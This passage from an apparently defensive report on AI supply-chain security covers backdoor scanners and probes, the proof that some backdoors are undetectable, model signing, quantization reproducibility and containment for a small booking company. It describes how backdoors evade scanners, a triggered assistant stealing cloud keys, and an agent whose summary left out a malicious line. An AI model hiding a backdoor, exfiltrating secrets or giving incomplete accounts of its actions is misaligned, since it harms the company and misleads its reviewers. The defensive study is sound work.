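Defenders can also look for a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a calculation on the weights that ranks every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. For 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger every time. The calculation was fixed before most of these triggers existed, so it could not have been tuned to fit those.

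The rule failed once the attacker trained the model to evade it. In eight models prepared this way, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, but stronger false signals elsewhere pushed it down the overall ranking. The paper proposes no fix. The models it tested also had only a few hundred million weights, while the booking company's model has seven billion.

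*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes another scanner, which combined several signals, including differences in the weights, unusual internal activity and suspicious outputs. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so its labels did not distinguish the fifth backdoored model from the clean ones.

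The strong label was therefore correct every time the scanner used it, but the weaker label was uninformative. Tanveer developed the scanner on these 22 models, so it may do worse on others. He presents it as a way to choose which models to examine more closely, and does not claim that a scan is enough to approve a model for use.

### Reading the model's internal activity

While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A triggered prompt can change these numbers before the model has written a word. To detect the change, researchers often train a probe, a small calculation that gives each prompt a score. In a simple version, *h* is the list of activations for the prompt and *d* is the average difference between two contrasting sets of examples:

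score = *d* · *h*

A high score means the model's internal state resembles one set more than the other. Matsuoka cites a study in which such probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give 50%.

Some of these probes used general contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger. This is a big advantage because a defender usually won't know the trigger. But the probe works only when the trigger appears, so it can detect poisoning while a model is in use but can't show beforehand that a model is clean.

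Even a good detector would give the booking company mostly false alarms. Suppose it caught 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of normal ones. With 400 requests a day, the programmers would get about four false alarms every day and one real alarm roughly every 28 days, so they would have to investigate more than a hundred warnings to find each real one.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined what the activations represent. The researchers used models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. They trained sparse autoencoders, programs that break activations into simpler patterns called features. Some features separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly.

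A feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily cause the behaviour. Removing certain other features stopped the model from switching languages, and adding some features made it switch without a trigger. In principle, a defender could disable a backdoor this way and keep using the model. However, the researchers already knew the triggers, and switching languages is much simpler than writing a subtle security flaw.

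### False alarms across three million models

A detector that works well on a test set can be almost useless on a whole hub, because nearly all the models there are clean. If a share *π* of models is bad, the detector catches a share *h* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of clean models, then the share of its alarms that are real is

*hπ* / (*hπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

Given the Malspark figure of five bad models in 3,273,389, a detector that caught all five with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would also raise about 3,270 false alarms. About one alarm in 656 would be real. If a specialist needed an hour to check each alarm, the false ones would take more than a year and a half of full-time work.

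The result depends heavily on how common malicious models are. At the rate that Ali and Case found in their first scan of Hugging Face, the same number of models would include about 1,280 malicious ones. The detector would still raise about 3,270 false alarms, but more than a quarter of its alarms would be real, so they would be worth checking. Nobody knows the rate for backdoors in weights, so nobody can say which of the two cases is closer to the truth.

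No test has shown that a weight scanner's false-alarm rate is anywhere near as low as 0.1%. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

A company that checks one model before using it has an easier decision than a hub. If the scanner flags the model, the company can choose another, and a false alarm wastes an afternoon. A hub that removed every flagged model would take down the work of thousands of honest people.

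### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Each of these methods depends on a backdoor leaving some trace. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can build backdoors that no practical test could find. Their proofs cover classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, and rely on common cryptographic assumptions that computers can't solve certain problems in a reasonable time.

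Their more general method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check without the key. If *f* is the honest model and *f′* the backdoored one, then:

- *f′(x)* = the attacker's answer, if the input *x* carries a valid signature;
- *f′(x)* = *f(x)*, if it does not.

A tester without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid signature, so both models give the same answer to every input the tester tries. Unlike the backdoor that fires on 0.009% of prompts, this one will not turn up in 33,000 tests, or even in 33 billion. Seeing one triggered input doesn't help the tester make another. Someone who can examine the weights might still find the part of the model that checks signatures.

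The second method hides the backdoor even from people who have the weights and the training data. The attacker trains the model normally but replaces some of the random numbers that training starts from with numbers that only look random. Telling the two apart would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve.

This stronger proof covers only certain simple networks, in which one layer of random numbers stays fixed while the rest of the model learns. Language models have dozens of layers, and training changes nearly all their weights, so the proof doesn't show that an attacker could hide a backdoor equally well in the booking company's coding model. It does rule out a detector that works on every kind of model.

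The proof also does not cover how hard ordinary backdoors are to detect. The 36 that Microsoft's scanner caught came from normal fine-tuning, which is how an attacker would most likely make one. The proof is also about finding a backdoor before it acts. If a triggered assistant tried to send the company's cloud keys to an unknown server, the company could see and block that connection without knowing anything about the weights.

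## Verifying where a model came from and limiting the damage

No scanner can rule out a backdoor in the booking company's model. The company can still check that its file is the one a known publisher released, and it can set up its systems so that a poisoned model does little harm.

### Hashes, pinned versions and bills of materials

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, the usual choice, gives 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of a chat template produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the company records the hash when it first downloads its model, it can recompute the hash later to see whether anything has changed. This takes a few seconds for a 3.5-gigabyte file.

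The recorded hash has to come from somewhere the attacker can't edit. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have posted the hash of their malicious files on the same page, and the downloaded files would have matched it.

Pinning means asking for one exact version of a model instead of whatever is currently under its name. It defeats an attacker who re-registers an abandoned name or swaps a file after people have begun to trust it. But if the pinned file is already bad, users will keep getting it. They also won't get the publisher's fixes, so someone has to decide when to move to a newer version.

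When a model is a folder, the pin should cover a list of every file's hash. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured how much time checking adds on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. Hashing the files as they arrived added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing them in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. A program on the same machine could still alter the files after the check, so they should be read-only from then on.

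A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a model, this can include the parent model, datasets, adapters, tools and licences. If someone finds a backdoor in a parent model, a company that keeps these lists can search them for every affected product. It can also use them to enforce rules automatically. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a group of servers that rejected a correctly signed model because its bill of materials showed an unacceptable licence.

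The reliability of these entries depends on the person who wrote them. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit offers a partial check by comparing two models' structure, tokenizers and weights to judge whether they share an origin, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Some of the patterns it compares survive fine-tuning, which helps expose false claims about a model's origin. But a backdoored copy of Llama is still related to Llama, so a match does not show that the copy is safe.

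### How a publisher signs a model and a user checks it

A digital signature connects a hash to a publisher. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, introduced a common format for signing models, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature covers a list of hashes for the whole release, including weights, settings and tokenizer files. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

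Publishers can use keys they already have, or use Sigstore, a free signing service that spares them from storing a key for years. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe the Sigstore route, which goes like this:

1. The publisher's computer hashes the files and creates a fresh pair of keys.
2. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft.
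3. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to that login, typically valid for about ten minutes.
4. The computer signs the list of hashes with the private key, which nobody needs again.
5. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that only ever grows, and returns proof of the entry.
6. The publisher uploads the signature, certificate and proof with the model.

The user's computer then hashes the downloaded files, compares them with the signed list, and checks the signature, the certificate and the proof. The user also has to state whose signature to expect. Otherwise, an impostor could sign a fake model under their own name and it would pass the checks.

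Meiklejohn and colleagues modelled the log on one that browsers rely on for website certificates, which was set up after the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a certificate issuer. If a thief uses a stolen login to sign a malicious model, the real publisher can discover this by checking the public log, but the log doesn't prevent the signing. The signing certificates' short life also depends on the software working correctly. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* reports a Sigstore flaw that turned a single stolen login token into permanent signing access.

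The main practical objections are that the tools are too immature and the checks too slow. Meiklejohn and colleagues address the second by timing the process on a server with 128 virtual processors. Hashing and signing the 27-gigabyte Mistral-7B repository took 1.45 seconds. Llama-3.1-405B, at nearly 2.3 terabytes, took about 32 minutes, almost all of it hashing. Checking a signature adds about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time. For a small company, the larger burden is finding out which signer's identity to expect and making the check part of every update.

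### Who signs models in 2026

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025, and its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows users how to check the signatures. IBM provides signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Cohere signs all its Command models on Hugging Face, as it announced in *Securing AI supply chains* (2025). Google's Kaggle has tried a prototype that signs models automatically during upload, which OpenSSF says would spare publishers any extra work.

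Hugging Face has long offered a different feature, commit signing, which lets publishers sign each change to a repository. It marks a change as verified if the signature matches a key in the publisher's account. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found commit signing on fewer than 2% of the hub's models. The figure is old and doesn't cover OMS, so it doesn't show how many models are signed now.

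Signing models is more common than checking their signatures. Kliukovkin found that whoever ran a model still had to check its signature manually at download. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that checks signatures before programs on a group of servers can use a model, but the booking company has only one machine in an office, so it would have to write its own script.

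*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign only part of a release, such as the weights, which leaves an attacker free to change templates and settings. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would have stopped the attack tested in the paper.

### Why the quantized copy falls outside the signature

Even if the developer signed the full-precision weights, that signature could not verify the booking company's model, which is a quantized copy with different bytes. The person who made the copy could sign it, but that signature would prove only who made it, not that the copy was made faithfully from the developer's weights.

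Someone could prove that by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write the conversion as

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*)

where *Q* is the quantized file, *W* the full-precision weights, *θ* the choice of precision for each part, *C* calibration data, *M* the tokenizer, template and other metadata, and *E* the software and machine that did the work. A verifier needs all of them to get exactly the same file.

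One study examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion under the study's rules. For 148, the weights and calibration data were obtainable in principle, but the build environment was missing, and GGUF has no field for it.

The details missing from model pages are small. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four repositories, but succeeded with only one using what the pages disclosed. After they supplied the exact precision of each part and one compiler setting, seven of the eight came out identical on a common type of processor. The setting controls how the machine rounds certain sums, and fixing it made no measurable difference to the quality of the model they tested. Publishers also have to supply the original calibration file, because when Liu and Tsai recomputed the calibration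 data from the same text, 141 of a model's 335 blocks of weights came out different.

Spot checks are a poor substitute for comparing the whole file. If an attacker changed ten blocks out of a million, a verifier would have to recompute about 259,000 randomly chosen blocks for a 95% chance of finding a changed one.

The simplest option for the booking company is to download the developer's signed weights and quantize them itself. This takes a 14-gigabyte download, some disk space and perhaps an afternoon the first time. The company then doesn't have to trust a stranger's quantized copy, but it is still not protected from a dishonest developer who has designed the weights to become harmful when quantized.

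### A valid signature on a poisoned model

A valid signature shows that a model file matches the developer's release, but the release itself may contain a backdoor. Suppose an attacker gets poisoned web pages into a developer's training data. The developer trains the model on secure machines, doesn't notice the poison, and signs the result. The hub and the booking company then both confirm the signature on a model that contains the backdoor. Google (2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that, if the training infrastructure is trustworthy, signing a model during training and checking it at every later step guarantees that "each model user can trust the model".

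Meiklejohn and colleagues, some of whom work on Google's own signing project, are more careful. They argue that models now pass through a supply chain much like that of ordinary software, with training data resembling the dependencies and training resembling the build. Users, however, still have to take a publisher's description at face value. Signing lets them check the publisher's identity and the exact files, but they write that users can't learn from a signature alone what the model does or how it was made.

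One proposal is for developers to also publish a cryptographic commitment to their training data, a short value that ties them to a specific dataset without revealing it. A developer could later prove that a particular document was or wasn't in the set. This would help an investigator who had already identified a poisoned page find out which models had trained on it, but it wouldn't show that a page was poisoned. For small models, developers can also prove that training followed the stated procedure, but no such proof has yet scaled to large models at a reasonable cost.

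The reason to sign models is therefore to protect against impostors, stolen accounts and altered copies. These are also the attacks that have had real victims or near misses so far, which seems reason enough to do it. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, leaves users to decide whom to trust. The booking company might accept only models signed by three named developers, and it would then need a plan in case one of them releases a bad model.

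### Containment at the booking company

Safetensors keeps code out of the weights file, but the company should still open any new model in a sandbox first. A virtual machine with no keys, source code or shared folders is a good choice because the company can delete it afterwards. A container uses fewer resources but shares the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core may let malware out. Setting up the sandbox takes a day or so, and giving it access to a graphics processor is a nuisance.

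Running a downloaded model doesn't require an internet connection, so the company can block the runtime's network access without losing anything. The agent program is harder to isolate, since it may need the code repository and a source of packages. Limiting it to a short list of permitted addresses would stop most attempts to send data out, but it would also disable web search and bring regular complaints about blocked pages. The ARTEX malware posted stolen credentials to Hugging Face, so only the machine that downloads models should be able to reach that site.

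The cloud keys are the easiest thing to improve, and I would put them ahead of any scanner in the order of work.

A coding assistant doesn't need release keys to write code. It can propose a change, and once a person has approved the change, a separate release system can obtain a key that is valid for an hour. A thief who got such a key at a random moment in that hour would have half an hour on average to use it. A backdoor that acts at once needs less time, so the key should also have few permissions, and none to delete backups. This takes some initial setup, and a job will occasionally fail because its key has expired.

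The company can review the chat template in minutes by comparing it line by line with the one in the developer's own repository. Most runtimes also let the company load the developer's version instead. Re-publishers sometimes edit a template to fix a bug, so a difference needs review but doesn't prove an attack. The company has to repeat the comparison at every update.

Human approval works only if people aren't asked too often. If the assistant made 4,000 tool calls a day, approving each one in five seconds would take over five and a half hours, and the reviewer would stop reading them before the end. Requiring approval only for calls that install software, delete data or release a product might leave 20 a day, which would take about ten minutes at half a minute each. The reviewer also needs to see the actual command or changed lines, because an agent's summary can omit them. In Fogel and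 colleagues' test with OpenHands, the summary left out the malicious line.

Reviewing generated code takes the most time of any control. At 400 lines an hour, 2,000 lines a day would take one programmer five hours. A small company will probably have to concentrate on logins, payments, permissions and new dependencies, and read the rest less closely. Tests help when they cover misuse as well as normal use. For example, a test that tries a week-old password-reset link would catch the flaw in the earlier example.

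The table sets these controls against the four dangers.

| Control | Code that runs on loading | Malicious chat template | Hidden behaviour in the weights | Fault in a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded hash and pinned version | Catches a later swap | Catches a later swap | Catches a later swap | No help |
| Signature from the expected publisher | Catches fakes and altered copies | Same, if it covers the template | Same, but misses a backdoor in the signed release | No help |
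| Bill of materials | Speeds up the search for affected products | Same | Same | Shows which products use the service |
| Safetensors | Keeps code out of the weights file | No help | No help | No help |
| Sandbox without secrets | Limits the damage | Limits it, if the agent runs inside | Limits it, if the agent runs inside | No help |
| No outward network access | Blocks most theft | Blocks most theft | Blocks most theft | Impossible, since the service is outside |
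| Short-lived keys with few permissions | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits it, if a key leaks |
| Reviewed template | No help | Removes it | No help | No help |
| Approval of consequential tool calls | No help | Stops some actions | Stops some actions | No help |
| Review of generated code | No help | Finds some flaws | Finds some flaws | No help |
| Less personal data in requests | No help | Leaves less to steal | Leaves less to steal | Leaves less to expose |

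The last column is nearly empty because, as with ChatGPT in 2023, only the provider can repair its own servers.

### Who must act under European law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure, to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against manipulated training data and pre-trained components. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as machinery. A coding assistant at a booking company is unlikely to count as high-risk.

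Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training a model with seven billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, at about six calculations per weight and token, takes roughly 6 × 10²³ calculations, about a sixteenth of the threshold. This duty would probably not apply to the developer of the booking company's model.

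The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, may affect the company more directly. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities. An early warning is due within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72. If the company sells its booking program in the EU and attackers exploit a flaw that a poisoned model wrote, the company must report it as the manufacturer, regardless of the flaw's origin. Small firms can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but it still applies to them.

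Most of that Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Companies will have to take care when choosing outside components and keep a bill of materials that lists at least a product's main dependencies. That list would include packages that the assistant added to the booking program, but not the assistant itself unless the company shipped it to the hotels.

### Official guidance and the hosted customer

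American and British agencies have published non-binding advice on many of the same points. *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), led by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA, advises developers to share hashes or signatures of model files as soon as training ends. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency with British and other partners, advises organisations that run models made by others to inspect an imported model in a secure development zone before it enters their normal systems. *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends signing training data and tracking its origin.

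A customer using a hosted model has legal rights mainly over its own data. If the booking company sends guests' details to a provider that handles them on its behalf, the GDPR requires a contract that commits the provider to follow the company's instructions, keep the data secure, delete or return it when the service ends, and supply enough information for an audit. The provider must also report a personal data breach to the company without undue delay. The company can ask for more, such as a fixed model version or a promise not to train on its requests, but a small customer usually has to choose from the terms on offer.

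If the company builds a hosted model into an assistant for its hotels, the AI Act also entitles it to technical documentation about the model's abilities and limits. The company has no general right to the weights, the full training data or the provider's internal logs, but it controls what it sends to the model, which tools it connects, and how quickly it can revoke a key.
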